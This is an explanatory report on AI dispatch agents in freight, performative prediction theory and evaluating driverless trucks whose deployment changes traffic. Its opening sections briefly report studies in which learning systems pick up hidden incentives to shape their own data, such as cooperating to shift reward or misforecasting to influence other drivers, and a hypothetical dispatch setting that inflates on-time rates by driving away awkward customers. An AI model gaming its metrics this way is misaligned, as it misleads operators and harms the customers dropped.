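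The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that if one learner gives up reward, the benefit goes to the next. This restored nearly normal behavior in both small tests, except that with ten learners and the shortest interval, cooperation still occurred up to 20 percent of the time. It did not work well on the simulated news site. A freight company could try something similar by rotating versions of its dispatch software among regions. But the method assumes that the copies don't affect one another, and regions that exchange trucks and loads do.

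*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds a distinction that helps when a company replaces one program with another. It defines one improvement as the average gain on the tasks that the current program receives, and another as

J(new) − J(old),

where J is each program's average reward on the tasks that it would itself attract. Suppose a new pricing program earns $20 more per load than the old one on last year's loads. Its quotes also attract awkward loads that earn $50 less each, and these come to make up half of its freight. The company gains $20 per load by the first measure and loses $5 by the second. Before the switch it can calculate only the first, because the new loads don't exist yet.

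### From toy tests to dispatch software

Krueger and colleagues' terms help separate what could happen in freight from what has happened. An incentive is present if some behavior would raise the score. It is revealed if the learner would pick up that behavior given enough training, and pursued if the learner actually does it. In the storm example, simple arithmetic shows that the incentive is present. Whether any dispatch software would find it depends on how the software works and how its owners choose between versions.

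Many planning products may be too simple to learn that turning away awkward customers improves their own statistics. Hill (2026), in the opinion piece *The AI your tech company is selling you isn’t AI*, argues that many "AI dispatch" tools are rules engines that learn very little. A fixed rule such as "take the load with the highest rate per mile" can't learn this at all.

The company that buys the software can still make the discovery by selecting among settings. Suppose it tries 20 settings of its dispatch rules, compares their on-time rates after a month, copies the best few and repeats, a process that closely resembles population-based training. One setting might result in high quotes for shippers with cramped docks, who then take their freight elsewhere. The on-time rate would rise even though no truck drove any better, and the company would keep the setting though nobody intended to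 drop those customers. This remains a hypothesis about freight, because the experiments used toy problems and there appears to be no published case of it at a carrier.

### AI agents at brokers and shippers

AI agents now make some of the decisions in ordinary trucking. The clearest case is C.H. Robinson, one of the largest American freight brokers (companies that match shippers' loads with carriers' trucks). In 2025 its chief executive, Dave Bozeman, said that AI handled half of all carrier bookings and quotes, according to FreightCaviar's *is this coming next*. In October 2026 the company introduced agents for international freight that cut quote times from days to minutes, according to The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026).

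Other companies have automated different parts of the job. Loadsmart (2026) launched agents that carry out freight work from start to finish inside the systems that large shippers already use, backed by human freight operators. DHL Supply Chain uses agents from the startup HappyRobot to handle routine calls and emails and to schedule appointments by phone, Transport Topics reported. A dock appointment largely determines when a truck drives the surrounding streets.

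The evidence for effects is mostly financial. C.H. Robinson's operating profit for the first half of 2025 was $393 million, up $88 million from a year earlier, although revenue fell. FreightCaviar cites analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen who found that no other major brokerage had widened its margins that year. C.H. Robinson again credited its AI program for its results in the second quarter of 2026 (Ohlemeier, 2026, *C.H. Robinson Extends Multi-Year Outperformance in Q2 2026*). But it had also cut its headcount by 20 percent since 2023, so the profits don't show how much the software contributed. They also don't show whether the software changed which loads move or when, which is what matters for the trucks.

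*C.H. Robinson’s $5.8B RXO acquisition aims to lead freight consolidation* (Fisher, 2026) describes a deal that joins two of the largest brokerages, so one company's choices may soon affect more freight. If the combined company prices all its loads with one system, a change to that system would alter the offers many carriers receive on the same day.

### Do carriers answer with agents of their own?

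Carriers can buy such agents. Hey Bubba, which sells an AI dispatcher to independent truckers, at first let its agent call about only one load at a time. Its newer Autopilot contacts several brokers in parallel by phone and email, uses each broker's offer to bargain with the others and books the load, according to Overdrive's *Hey Bubba, why hasn't AI taken over trucking?*. *What Is Automated Broker Calling?* (Paiziev, 2026), a post on Numeo's company blog, describes Numeo's voice agents, which also negotiate rates with brokers. FleetOwner's *Automation reshapes for-hire trucking* describes earlier, simpler bots that scan shippers' websites for loads and submit a rate from the carrier's pricing algorithm.

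FreightWaves' *SFOO Summit*, from July 2025, presents the case that carriers need AI agents to keep up with brokers' technology. FreightWaves' *AI moving from back office to driver’s seat in trucking operations* reports that AI has begun to carry out dispatchers' core tasks, and that carriers and brokers now have to work out how quickly they can adopt it without losing control. There appears to be no independent count of how many carriers use negotiating agents, or how often these agents bargain with each other.

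Numeo's *The Carrier's Guide to AI Agents in Freight* lists the criteria its load-matching agents use to filter offers: lanes, equipment, minimum rate per mile, maximum empty miles, preferred brokers and schedule. The agents then score the remaining loads by profit. The criteria don't include weather or road type, which is reasonable for a trucker who can judge both in person. An operator of driverless trucks that bought similar software would have to add them, much as a planner of transfer hubs has to add the difficulty of the access road.

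### Agents in simulated freight markets

The best evidence of how such agents affect a market comes from simulations. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, tested a broker's negotiating program in 115,125 artificial negotiations. Two of the three work for a logistics company, but they used no real transactions. A formula sets the price, and a language model, if the broker uses one, only puts the offer into words. Unless the target changes during the talks, the offer in round t of T is

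offer = minimum + (t/T)^(1/β) · (target − minimum), with β = 3/s,

where s is the gap between the minimum and target rates, as a percentage of the minimum. With a gap of 2 percent, the broker has conceded 63 percent of it halfway through the talks. With a gap of 12 percent, it has conceded only 6 percent.

This rule also affects which freight gets booked. In the tests with scripted carriers, the program reached agreement on 68.4 percent of loads with narrow gaps and 60.6 percent of those with wide ones. The kind of carrier made a larger difference. When language models played the carriers, the overall agreement rate rose from 64.4 to 75.8 percent. Models told to bargain hard reached a deal 52.9 percent of the time, compared with 4.4 percent for scripted hard bargainers. If real agents are equally accommodating, some loads that now go unbooked would be booked, but the result comes from one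 fairly small model.

In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a market in which 50 shippers, each run by a language model, chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. Each shipper ranked three carriers, and the load went to its highest-ranked carrier with room for it. Carriers raised their prices when demand exceeded their capacity.

On the first day, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favored the same carrier when given the same set. The three most popular carriers together drew 79 percent of first choices on average. Full trucks and higher prices then spread out demand, and the top three's share settled at 42 percent, still more than twice what random choice would give. In the process, the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 in the model's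 units.

Selective feedback did less harm than theories of reputation predict. Ratings came only from completed shipments, so a carrier with no ratings could have stayed unused forever, but the popular carriers filled up and shippers had to try others. One carrier with a true reliability of 0.90 began with a rating of 0.25 from four reviews, served 81 loads and finished with a rating of 0.84. A planner that runs short of good options can therefore correct errors it would keep if it had plenty of choice. By the same reasoning, a driverless fleet with more offers than trucks can keep refusing the same docks, even if it has misjudged them.

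The team tried four changes to the market, and only one clearly helped. When shippers could see how much room each carrier had left that day, the pile-up never formed, and shippers' average gain per load roughly doubled. Mixing models from different companies had no clear effect.

The first-day pile-up is probably a worst case, since all fifty shippers used the same instructions apart from a stated priority, and real companies would write their own. The carriers also had no agents to respond for them. A larger limitation for driverless trucks is that the simulated market has no roads, and a load's origin and destination don't affect which carrier suits it, so the simulation can't predict whether a cheap, reliable driverless fleet would be offered harder trips. If such a fleet became the favorite, it would probably get far more requests than it could carry, and its own load-acceptance software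 would decide which roads the trucks drove.

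## Does retraining catch up with a world that reacts to the model?

When a fleet's conditions change, the developer usually retrains the model on newer data and releases it again. If the model's own use caused the change, each release can change the conditions again. Repeated retraining may shrink the mismatch between the model and the new conditions until it no longer matters, or the mismatch may persist however often the developer retrains. Since 2020, researchers have worked out much of what determines which happens.

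### The distribution map

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its standard form, calling a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant it considers risky, which makes the applicant more likely to default. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely. Fybish and Susnjak describe a model of hospital readmissions whose high-risk predictions may trigger preventive care that helps patients avoid readmission.

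Write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and z for one observation, meaning what the system sensed and what happened next. The distribution map D gives, for each model θ, the distribution D(θ) of the observations that would follow if a developer deployed it. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on one observation. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

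PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ appears twice, as the model being tested and as a cause of the test data. Ordinary training treats the data as fixed and does not account for the model's effect on them.

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the stable model produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Stable and optimal models are generally different. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is much easier to check than optimality. An engineer can deploy the model, retrain once and see whether anything changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, the engineer would have to know what data every other model would have produced.

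### A truck that invites cut-ins

Suppose a truck forecasts how many cars will cut in ahead of it per 1,000 miles, and leaves a longer gap when it forecasts more cut-ins. The longer gap leads more cars to cut in, as may have happened with the Waymo cars described earlier. In this example, the actual number is 10 plus 0.4 times the forecast (an invented figure, since nobody has published one for driverless trucks). After each period, the developer sets the new forecast to the number just observed. The table also shows stronger feedback, with a slope of 1.1 instead of 0.4.

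| Round | Forecast, slope 0.4 | Actual, slope 0.4 | Forecast, slope 1.1 | Actual, slope 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 21 |
| 2 | 14 | 15.6 | 21 | 33.1 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 16.24 | 33.1 | 46.4 |
| Eventually | 16.67 | 16.67 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

With a slope of 0.4, each round's error is 0.4 times the one before, and the forecast settles at 16.67. At that point it is exactly right. But drivers now cut in two thirds more often than they would ahead of a truck that forecast none, and the extra 6.67 cut-ins are the truck's own doing. (Forecasting none would be no solution, because the truck would then follow too closely.)

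With a slope of 1.1, each additional cut-in in the forecast leads to 1.1 more on the road, so the forecast keeps rising but is always too low. On a real highway, the growth would end when the truck couldn't widen its gap any further or there were no more cars to cut in.

### Why retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem gives a general condition for convergence. It uses three quantities:

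- Sensitivity, ε: changing the model's parameters by one unit shifts the data by at most ε. The shift is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- Smoothness, β: moving an observation by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at most β.
- Strong convexity, γ: the loss curves upward everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ.

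Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ε · β / γ < 1.

To see why, take two models one unit apart. Their data differ by at most ε. That difference tilts the loss by at most ε · β. Because the slope of the loss rises by at least γ for every unit of distance from its minimum, a tilt of that size can move the minimum by at most ε · β / γ. So if G(θ) is the model that comes out of retraining on the data from θ,

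‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (ε · β / γ) · ‖θ − θ′‖.

If the factor is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and repeated rounds make them all converge to one point. Squared error has β = γ = 2, so the condition reduces to a slope below 1, which the cut-in example meets with ε = 0.4.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that the theorem fails if any of its conditions is missing. For example, a loss that is linear in the parameter has no curvature, so retraining can jump back and forth between the ends of the permitted range, however weak the feedback is.

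### The best forecast is wrong on purpose

A stable forecast is accurate, but accuracy may not be all that the operator wants. Suppose each cut-in also costs the operator 3 units, on top of the squared error of the forecast. If f is the forecast and y = 10 + 0.4f is the number of cut-ins that follows, the total is

(f − y)² + 3y = (0.6f − 10)² + 30 + 1.2f.

The total is lowest at f = 15, where 16 cut-ins occur and the total is 1 + 48 = 49. At the stable forecast of 16.67, it is 0 + 50 = 50. The optimal forecast is one cut-in too low, but it gives a lower total because a truck that forecasts fewer cut-ins leaves a shorter gap and attracts fewer.

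Retraining never arrives at this forecast. It takes the observed number of cut-ins as given, so it treats the total penalty, at 3 per cut-in, as something the forecast can't change, and its best response is to match the observation. A method that did arrive at this forecast would have learned to misforecast to influence other drivers. Krueger and colleagues' experiments exposed this kind of incentive. A truck that plans for 15 cut-ins when 16 will come is also slightly underprepared. A developer can avoid the conflict by keeping the forecast accurate and choosing the gap in a separate step that explicitly accounts for the gap's effect on cut-ins.

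Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models can't be far apart when the feedback is weak. The distance is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. This bound can be loose. In the example, with forecasts between 0 and 20, L is 39 and the bound is 15.6 cut-ins, but the true distance is 1.67.

### When the world also drifts by itself

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine endogenous and exogenous shift in one formula. In round t, the data come from

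D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) · D(θ) + α_t · P_t,

where P_t is a distribution that the model doesn't affect and α_t is its share. The factor in the convergence condition becomes (1 − α_t) · ε · β / γ, so outside data make it easier for retraining to settle. Take the truck with a slope of 1.1 and suppose that a fifth of its data come from traffic that ignores it, with a constant 10 cut-ins per 1,000 miles. The effective slope falls to 0.88 and the forecast converges, though only at about 83 cut-ins per 1,000 miles. Convergence alone is therefore no sign of acceptable conditions.

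If the outside part keeps moving, so does the stable model, and retraining can only follow it. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total loss from following is at most proportional to the starting error plus the total distance the stable model moves. In the original example with a slope of 0.4, suppose growing traffic adds one cut-in per 1,000 miles between one retraining and the next. The forecast ends up a constant 1.67 cut-ins behind, 1 from the traffic and 0.67 from the feedback. More frequent retraining would reduce the lag, but each round would use data from fewer miles.

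Lee and Zrnic also analyze methods that track the optimal model instead of the stable one. These methods deploy slightly altered versions of the model to measure how the world responds to each. For a truck, that would mean varying its following distance on public roads to see how other drivers react. The theory doesn't include the danger of these trials.

### Margins that change the traffic they measure

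A truck also needs a safety margin around its predictions of where other vehicles will go. Conformal prediction is a standard way to set one. Engineers record how far off the predictions were in K past encounters, sort these errors from smallest to largest, and use the one at position (K + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the margin, where ε is the permitted failure rate (not the sensitivity above). With 250 encounters and a permitted rate of 15 percent, the margin is the 214th smallest error. If the next encounter comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its error will fall within the margin at least 85 percent of the time, however poor the predictor is. But a truck that adopts the margin drives differently and other drivers respond, so new encounters no longer come from that distribution.

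Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, treat this as a performative problem and recalibrate repeatedly. The vehicle drives with its current margin, records new encounters and computes a new margin from them. It then moves 80 or 90 percent of the way from the old margin to the new one, to damp fluctuations, and repeats the process until the margin barely changes. The process converges to a single margin if

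L_MPC · L_CP < 1.

L_CP is the most that the computed margin can change per unit of change in the encounters. L_MPC is the most that the encounters can change per unit of change in the margin. (MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again.) As with retraining, a change dies out if it shrinks each time it goes around the loop. Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions, so convergence depends mainly on how strongly the vehicles react to the margin.

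They tested the method in simulation, with vehicles that start on a circle and head roughly for the opposite side, so that their paths cross. A run succeeds if the vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds and nobody collides. Only one vehicle used a margin in the tests with two vehicles, while all did in the tests with three. One version of the method recalibrates the margin in four rounds of 250 encounters. Another also retrains the predictor in each round. The main comparison is a margin calibrated once from 1,000 encounters.

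| Method | Collisions, two vehicles | Errors beyond margin (limit 15%) | Success, two vehicles | Collisions, three vehicles | Errors beyond margin (limit 10%) | Success, three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43% | – | 57% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

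The improvement in success rate of "up to 9.6 percent" in the abstract is a relative gain. With three vehicles, the rate rose from 88.5 to 97.0 percent, or 8.5 percentage points. This gain required retraining the predictor, since recalibration alone did slightly worse than a single calibration in that test.

The single calibration gives a margin that is far too wide with two vehicles, and the cautious vehicle takes long detours or ends up in a deadlock. With three vehicles the margin is too narrow, and four errors in ten exceed it. An engineer who knew only that the other vehicles would react could not have known whether to widen or narrow the margin.

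The results for individual rounds are less reassuring. In the two-vehicle test with recalibration alone, the collision rate was 42.5 percent with no margin and zero with the first margin. It rose to 6.5 percent in the next round, then fell to 2.5 and 0.5 percent. The wide first margin probably made the encounters milder, so the errors looked small and the next margin was too tight. On a highway, that 6.5 percent would be real crashes that happened before the system reached a margin that works.

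With three vehicles, the recalibrated margins start changing again if the process continues past its stopping point. Binny and Dixit conclude that this fixed point is unstable, which suggests that the contraction condition doesn't hold there. Success peaked at 89.5 percent in the second round, but the stopping rule didn't end the process until the fourth. The amount of smoothing needs tuning by hand. The method has been tested only in simulation, against vehicles with much the same controller, and human drivers may react less consistently.

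Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim for safety in every round. They criticize a similar iterative method because its guarantee holds only after convergence, an objection that applies equally to Binny and Dixit's. Their planner starts with a margin wide enough for any permitted plan. Before each update, it adds an allowance for how much the other party could react to the change:

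new margin = measured margin + β_T · size of the change in the plan,

where β_T limits how far the other party's path can shift per unit of change. Suppose that a car's measured margin around a pedestrian is 1.2 meters. If an update changes the car's acceleration by up to 0.5 meters per second squared, and β_T is 0.8 meters per unit, the new margin is 1.6 meters. Once the new plan has run, fresh measurements may allow a smaller one. Simulations of a car with a pedestrian and of a small drone support the guarantee. Its weak point is β_T. Somebody has to know in advance how strongly people can react, and a limit that covers every driver on Interstate 45 might leave the truck too cautious to change lanes.

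### Stability when the response is abrupt

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem and both margin methods assume that a small change in the software produces a small change in the world. But many decisions depend on thresholds. Suppose a dispatcher moves trips to the night whenever the truck's software forecasts 15 or more cut-ins per 1,000 miles. The actual rate is 20 by day and 10 at night. If the forecast is 10, the trips stay in the daytime and the rate is 20. Retraining then raises the forecast to 20, the trips move to the night, and the rate falls to 10. The forecast alternates between 10 and 20 and is always off by 10. No forecast is stable, because a forecast of 15 or more leads to a rate of 10, and a lower one leads to a rate of 20.

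A developer can do better by keeping old data. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining reaches a stable model in a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier deployments as well as the latest one. If the developer in the dispatch example forecasts the average of everything observed so far, the forecasts settle near 15. The trips then alternate irregularly between day and night, and the forecast is off by about 5 instead of 10.

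Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that choosing at random among all the models a "no regret" learning method has produced gives a stable mixture. Stable means that, on average, no single model would have done better on the data that results from using the mixture. A method's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, on the same data, and a method has no regret if its regret per round shrinks toward zero whatever data arrive. Gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little after each observation, has this property for convex losses, and so does retraining on all past data if the loss is strongly convex. After T rounds, the mixture falls short of exact stability by at most the regret divided by T.

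The proof makes no assumption about how the world responds. The limit on regret holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the next data, so it also holds against drivers who only react to the model. The remaining difference, between the loss on the observations that arrived and the expected loss, averages out to zero.

Randomizing over a mixture of models also makes it computationally tractable to find a stable solution. Once ε · β / γ is clearly above 1, finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method that works in general.

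This kind of stability does not guarantee accurate forecasts or safe traffic. In the dispatch example, the mixture is stable because 15 is the best single forecast for a record of tens and twenties, but the forecast is still wrong on every trip. The comparison also uses the data that the mixture produced, so it does not test whether another model would have led to safer traffic. Farina and Perdomo cite worst cases in which a stable solution has the highest possible performative risk.

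### How many deployments it takes

Farina and Perdomo then asked how many times a developer must release new software to reach stability. This matters because collecting data is often easier than releasing a new model. They note that a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes a procedure that needs roughly d · log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and ε is now the permitted shortfall from stability. The earlier approach needed a number that grows as a power of 1/ε. When ε is small, no method can succeed with far fewer deployments than the new procedure.

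After each deployment, the procedure finds the direction in which changing the model's parameters would lower the loss on the data that the model provoked. It uses that direction to rule out part of the remaining range of models, then tries one from the middle of what is left. At the end, it computes offline how often to use each model it tried. If the response is gentle enough that ε · β / γ in the original theorem is at most 1, the developer can replace this mixture with a single model that has the average parameters. For trucks, this simplifies the safety case, which then covers one version of the software instead of dozens used at random.

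Even this number is large for a truck developer. With ten parameters and a permitted shortfall of 0.001, the formula gives about 69 deployments, ignoring constant factors. At four releases a year, that would take 17 years. A driving system based on neural networks has far more than ten parameters, so the result is useful only for a small component, such as a model with a handful of parameters that forecasts cut-ins.

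The procedure also needs a convex loss, one with no separate valleys in which a search can get stuck. Farina and Perdomo give an example with a nonconvex loss for which no mixture comes close to stability. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, so although the procedure works for any distribution map, it isn't guaranteed to work for every model.

### Which signals survive retraining

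In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) asks what a model learns if much of its data reflects its own influence. Hardt splits the average outcome into a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the model, and feedback proportional to the prediction. The cut-in example has this form, with a stable signal of 10 and a feedback slope of 0.4.

In such a case, the developer can calculate the stable forecast without waiting for retraining to converge. Successive forecasts of 10, 14 and 15.6 rise by 4 and then by 1.6, and the ratio of the two steps is the slope, 0.4. The stable signal is 14 − 0.4 · 10 = 10, and the stable forecast is 10/(1 − 0.4) = 16.67. Hardt notes that the calculation no longer isolates the feedback if the environment changes over time. For example, if growing traffic had added one cut-in before the last observation, the forecasts would be 10, 14 and 16.6. The developer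 would then infer a slope of 0.65 and a stable forecast of 21.4, but the correct forecast for the new traffic is 18.3.

When feedback is strong, retraining needs a penalty on large predictions, which statisticians call regularization. If the penalty has the same weight as the squared error, the best forecast is half the observed number. The truck with a slope of 1.1 then settles at a forecast of 11.1 cut-ins, while 22.2 occur. Comparisons between roads are still correct if the feedback is equally strong on all of them, because a stretch with twice the underlying rate then gets twice the forecast. Hardt concludes that retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal but not its size. That is enough to rank videos or pick the calmer of two routes, but not to decide how much room a truck needs to brake.

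Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Nonlinear Performative Prediction*, show in a similar way that retraining converges for more complicated models. It does so when the product of a weight C and the sensitivity, which they measure through changes in prediction error, is below 1. The developer chooses C, which sets how much reducing the model's errors matters relative to keeping its parameters small. A low enough C makes retraining converge, but the model then fits its data less closely.

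Hardt also finds that retraining copes well with a change in exposure. If the model is flexible enough to fit each condition separately, the best forecast for each condition stays the same however much the model changes how often that condition occurs. Feedback through the weights w(c) therefore does little harm to such a forecast, and the difficulty comes from feedback through the rates r(c). But every condition must keep appearing in the data. The planner in the earlier example breaks this requirement by refusing all loads from certain docks.

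### Where trucks break the assumptions

The basic theory assumes that the world has finished responding before the developer retrains. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as the environment reacting to each model as if it were the first one deployed. But commuters may take months to adapt, and roads and warehouses take years. Suppose the cut-in rate starts at 10 and each quarter moves only a tenth of the way toward 10 + 0.4 times the forecast, and that the developer retrains every quarter. After a year the forecast is 11.13 and the actual rate is 11.46. Because the feedback is slow, the error is only 0.33 and the model looks stable, but the rate is still rising toward 16.67 and will need almost seven more years to come within one cut-in of it.

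Several companies run trucks on the same highways, and drivers may not tell their trucks apart. If the cut-in rate is 10 plus 0.4 times the sum of the companies' forecasts, two companies that both keep retraining settle at 50 cut-ins per 1,000 miles. With three, the combined slope is 1.2 and the forecasts grow without limit, although each company would measure a harmless slope of 0.4 if it changed only its own software. Farina and Perdomo's work on online algorithms covers this case too. If every company uses a no-regret method, the joint record of all their models is a stable mixture. But to deploy that mixture, the companies would have to switch between versions in step, and competitors have little reason to coordinate their releases.

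Driverless trucks respond abruptly to changing conditions because an operational design domain (ODD) is largely a list of thresholds. A truck drives if the forecast rain is just below the limit and waits if it is just above, so a tiny change in a weather model can shift a whole day's traffic. Randomizing among models restores stability in theory, but an operator would have to explain why two identical trucks made different choices in the same weather.

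The most serious mismatch is that the distribution map depends only on the model, while most of the changes described so far depend on how many trucks there are, what they cost and where their owners send them. Suppose the feedback slope is 0.05 with 25 trucks, because few drivers have learned how the trucks behave, and 0.4 with 200. Retraining with the small fleet leads to an exactly correct forecast of 10.5 cut-ins per 1,000 miles. If the operator then adds 175 trucks with the same software, the rate rises to 14.2, about a third more than forecast. The theory would predict no change, because its only input is the model.

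## How can an agent be evaluated when its deployment changes the test conditions?

An operator that grows its fleet from 25 trucks to 200 starts with test results from only the smaller fleet. It needs more than one method to find out whether the mix of conditions has changed, whether the incident rate within any condition has changed, and whether its own trucks caused the change.

| Method | Changed mix of conditions | Changed rate within a condition | Whether the fleet caused it |
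|---|---|---|---|
| Re-averaging old results | Corrects for it | Misses it | No |
| Shift tests on road data | Finds it | Finds some of it | No |
| Human crash rates matched to the fleet's routes | Corrects for it | Finds it after many miles, unless human drivers are affected too | No |
| Simulation with responsive traffic | Needs it as an input | Only reactions that engineers build in | Only inside the simulator |
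| Staged rollout with recorded forecasts | Finds it | Finds it for frequent events | Suggestive |
| Switching whole corridors on and off | Finds it | Finds quick reactions | Yes |

### Re-averaging old results

Importance weighting re-averages old test results so that each condition counts as often as it occurs in the new exposure distribution. An incident from the old tests counts w_new(c)/w_old(c) times, where w(c) is the share of miles in condition c. In this invented example, as before, moving the ends of the trip from hubs to docks raises the share of miles on local streets from 0.8 to 6.25 percent. Both before and after the move, 8 percent of highway miles are wet.

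| Condition | Incidents per million miles | Share in testing | Share now | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry highway | 0.5 | 91.3% | 86.25% | 0.95 |
| Wet highway | 1.5 | 7.9% | 7.5% | 0.95 |
| Local streets | 6 | 0.8% | 6.25% | 7.8 |

The average rises from 0.62 to 0.92 incidents per million miles, and the operator can calculate this before sending any trucks to a dock. But if ruts raise the rate on wet highways to 2.0, the true average is 0.96. Reweighting still gives 0.92 because the old data come from a smoother road. The average is off by only 0.04, but on wet highways the trucks have a third more incidents per mile than the old data show.

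Large weights also magnify the effect of chance on the estimate. Of 10 million test miles, only 80,000 would be on local streets, where the fleet should expect about half an incident. If no local incident happens, which has a 62 percent chance, the operator would put the local rate at zero and the reweighted average would fall to 0.54. If one happens, which has a 30 percent chance, the average would rise to 1.3. Neither figure is close to 0.92. Reweighting cannot help with a condition that never occurred in testing, such as snow.

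### Finding a shift in road data

A list of conditions such as dry, wet and local misses any difference its writers didn't think of. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to define the conditions instead. The team, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, used about 177,000 recordings, each 10 to 15 seconds long, of cut-ins during road tests of automated vehicles. The network compressed each recording of the vehicle, its neighbors and the road layout into 64 numbers, so that similar scenes got similar numbers.

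The team then trained a classifier to tell from those numbers whether a scene came from the old period or the new one. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, and it is right half the time. If its accuracy is a, then

2 · (a − ½)

is, apart from sampling error, a lower limit on the distance between the two periods. (The distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two periods give to any one set of scenes.) With the software version fixed, accuracy was 53.4 percent between weeks in one region and 66.5 percent between regions in the same week, so the distances are at least 0.07 and 0.33.

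The method stops below about 51 percent, where there is no clear shift, and above about 60 percent, where the two sets differ almost everywhere. In between, it searches for groups of similar scenes that are more common in one period than the other. It weights the old scenes in each group by the group's new share divided by its old share, up to a cap. All other scenes keep a weight of 1. Between weeks, the method detected a change in the number of cut-ins by large vehicles, more U-turns, and temporary roadworks where the test vehicle slowed and others cut in.

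These tests measured whether a scene counted as uncomfortable under a company formula, not whether anyone crashed. When the team corrected one week's rate of uncomfortable scenes to estimate the rates in two later weeks, the estimates were off by 0.96 and 0.50 percent. In a second test, on three whole days of driving, the correction reduced errors from 4.21 and 6.49 percent to 0.63 and 0.97 percent.

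Those errors are suspiciously small. Each day had about 90,000 scenes, of which roughly 1,000 were uncomfortable. A count of 1,000 varies by about 3 percent through chance, so even a perfect correction for exposure would usually leave a larger error. This may be because the 64 numbers also describe the test vehicle's own speed and acceleration. Hard braking probably makes a scene uncomfortable, so the correction may be using part of the outcome it is meant to predict.

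The method also assumes that similar scenes have the same rate of discomfort in both periods. If commuters start cutting in more closely, the scenes change, and the classifier may detect this without identifying the cause. Ruts are harder to detect because the inputs don't include the road surface. Two braking maneuvers could have similar inputs even though one took place on a film of water.

For a new corridor, the 60 percent cutoff is the main obstacle. The regions that Lu and colleagues compared were above it, so an operator could learn that its Houston results don't transfer to Phoenix but wouldn't get a corrected figure. The search for local differences is also sensitive to tuning, and found none when it used 128 numbers per scene instead of 64.

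### Drawing tests from a model of the domain

In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) instead writes down the expected exposure first and then draws tests from it. Like an incident rate, a test score depends on the mix of cases. For example, a program that recognizes 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs scores 94 percent if nine in ten test images show cats, but 86 percent if nine in ten show dogs.

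For a real ODD, engineers list the things a vehicle can meet, divide each property into ranges, and attach probabilities. A table of every combination would be unmanageable, so Wiesbrock asks only for the overall share of each value and a rule for each dependency, and an algorithm fills in the rest. Without the dependency rules, if 8 percent of a fleet's miles are wet and 6.25 percent are local, the share that is both could be anything from zero to 6.25 percent. Planning software could change that share without changing either total, by moving dock visits from dry mornings to rainy afternoons and highway legs the other way.

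Wiesbrock also proposes dividing the conditions finely enough that the failure rate is likely to be the same for every test within a class. Drizzle and cloudbursts would then be in separate classes. The number of tests depends on the target. To show with 95 percent confidence that the system fails in fewer than one case in 1,000, about 3,000 representative tests must all succeed.

The worked example is an automatic train, which has simpler surroundings than a truck. For trucks, the probabilities are the weak point, because engineers have to supply them before the fleet has changed the conditions it operates in. If the probabilities turn out to be wrong, engineers can re-average the old test results using better probabilities, but the limits of importance weighting then apply again.

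### Human drivers as the yardstick

An incident rate means little without knowing how human drivers would have done on the same roads. Waymo's researchers have built detailed benchmarks for this. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometers. They calculated the human crash rate λ(s) in each cell s from police reports and traffic counts, then weighted it by m(s), the miles Waymo's driverless cars had covered there:

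benchmark = Σ m(s) · λ(s) / Σ m(s).

This applies importance weighting to the human drivers. In San Francisco it raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, because Waymo's cars drove more in the parts of the city where people crash more often.

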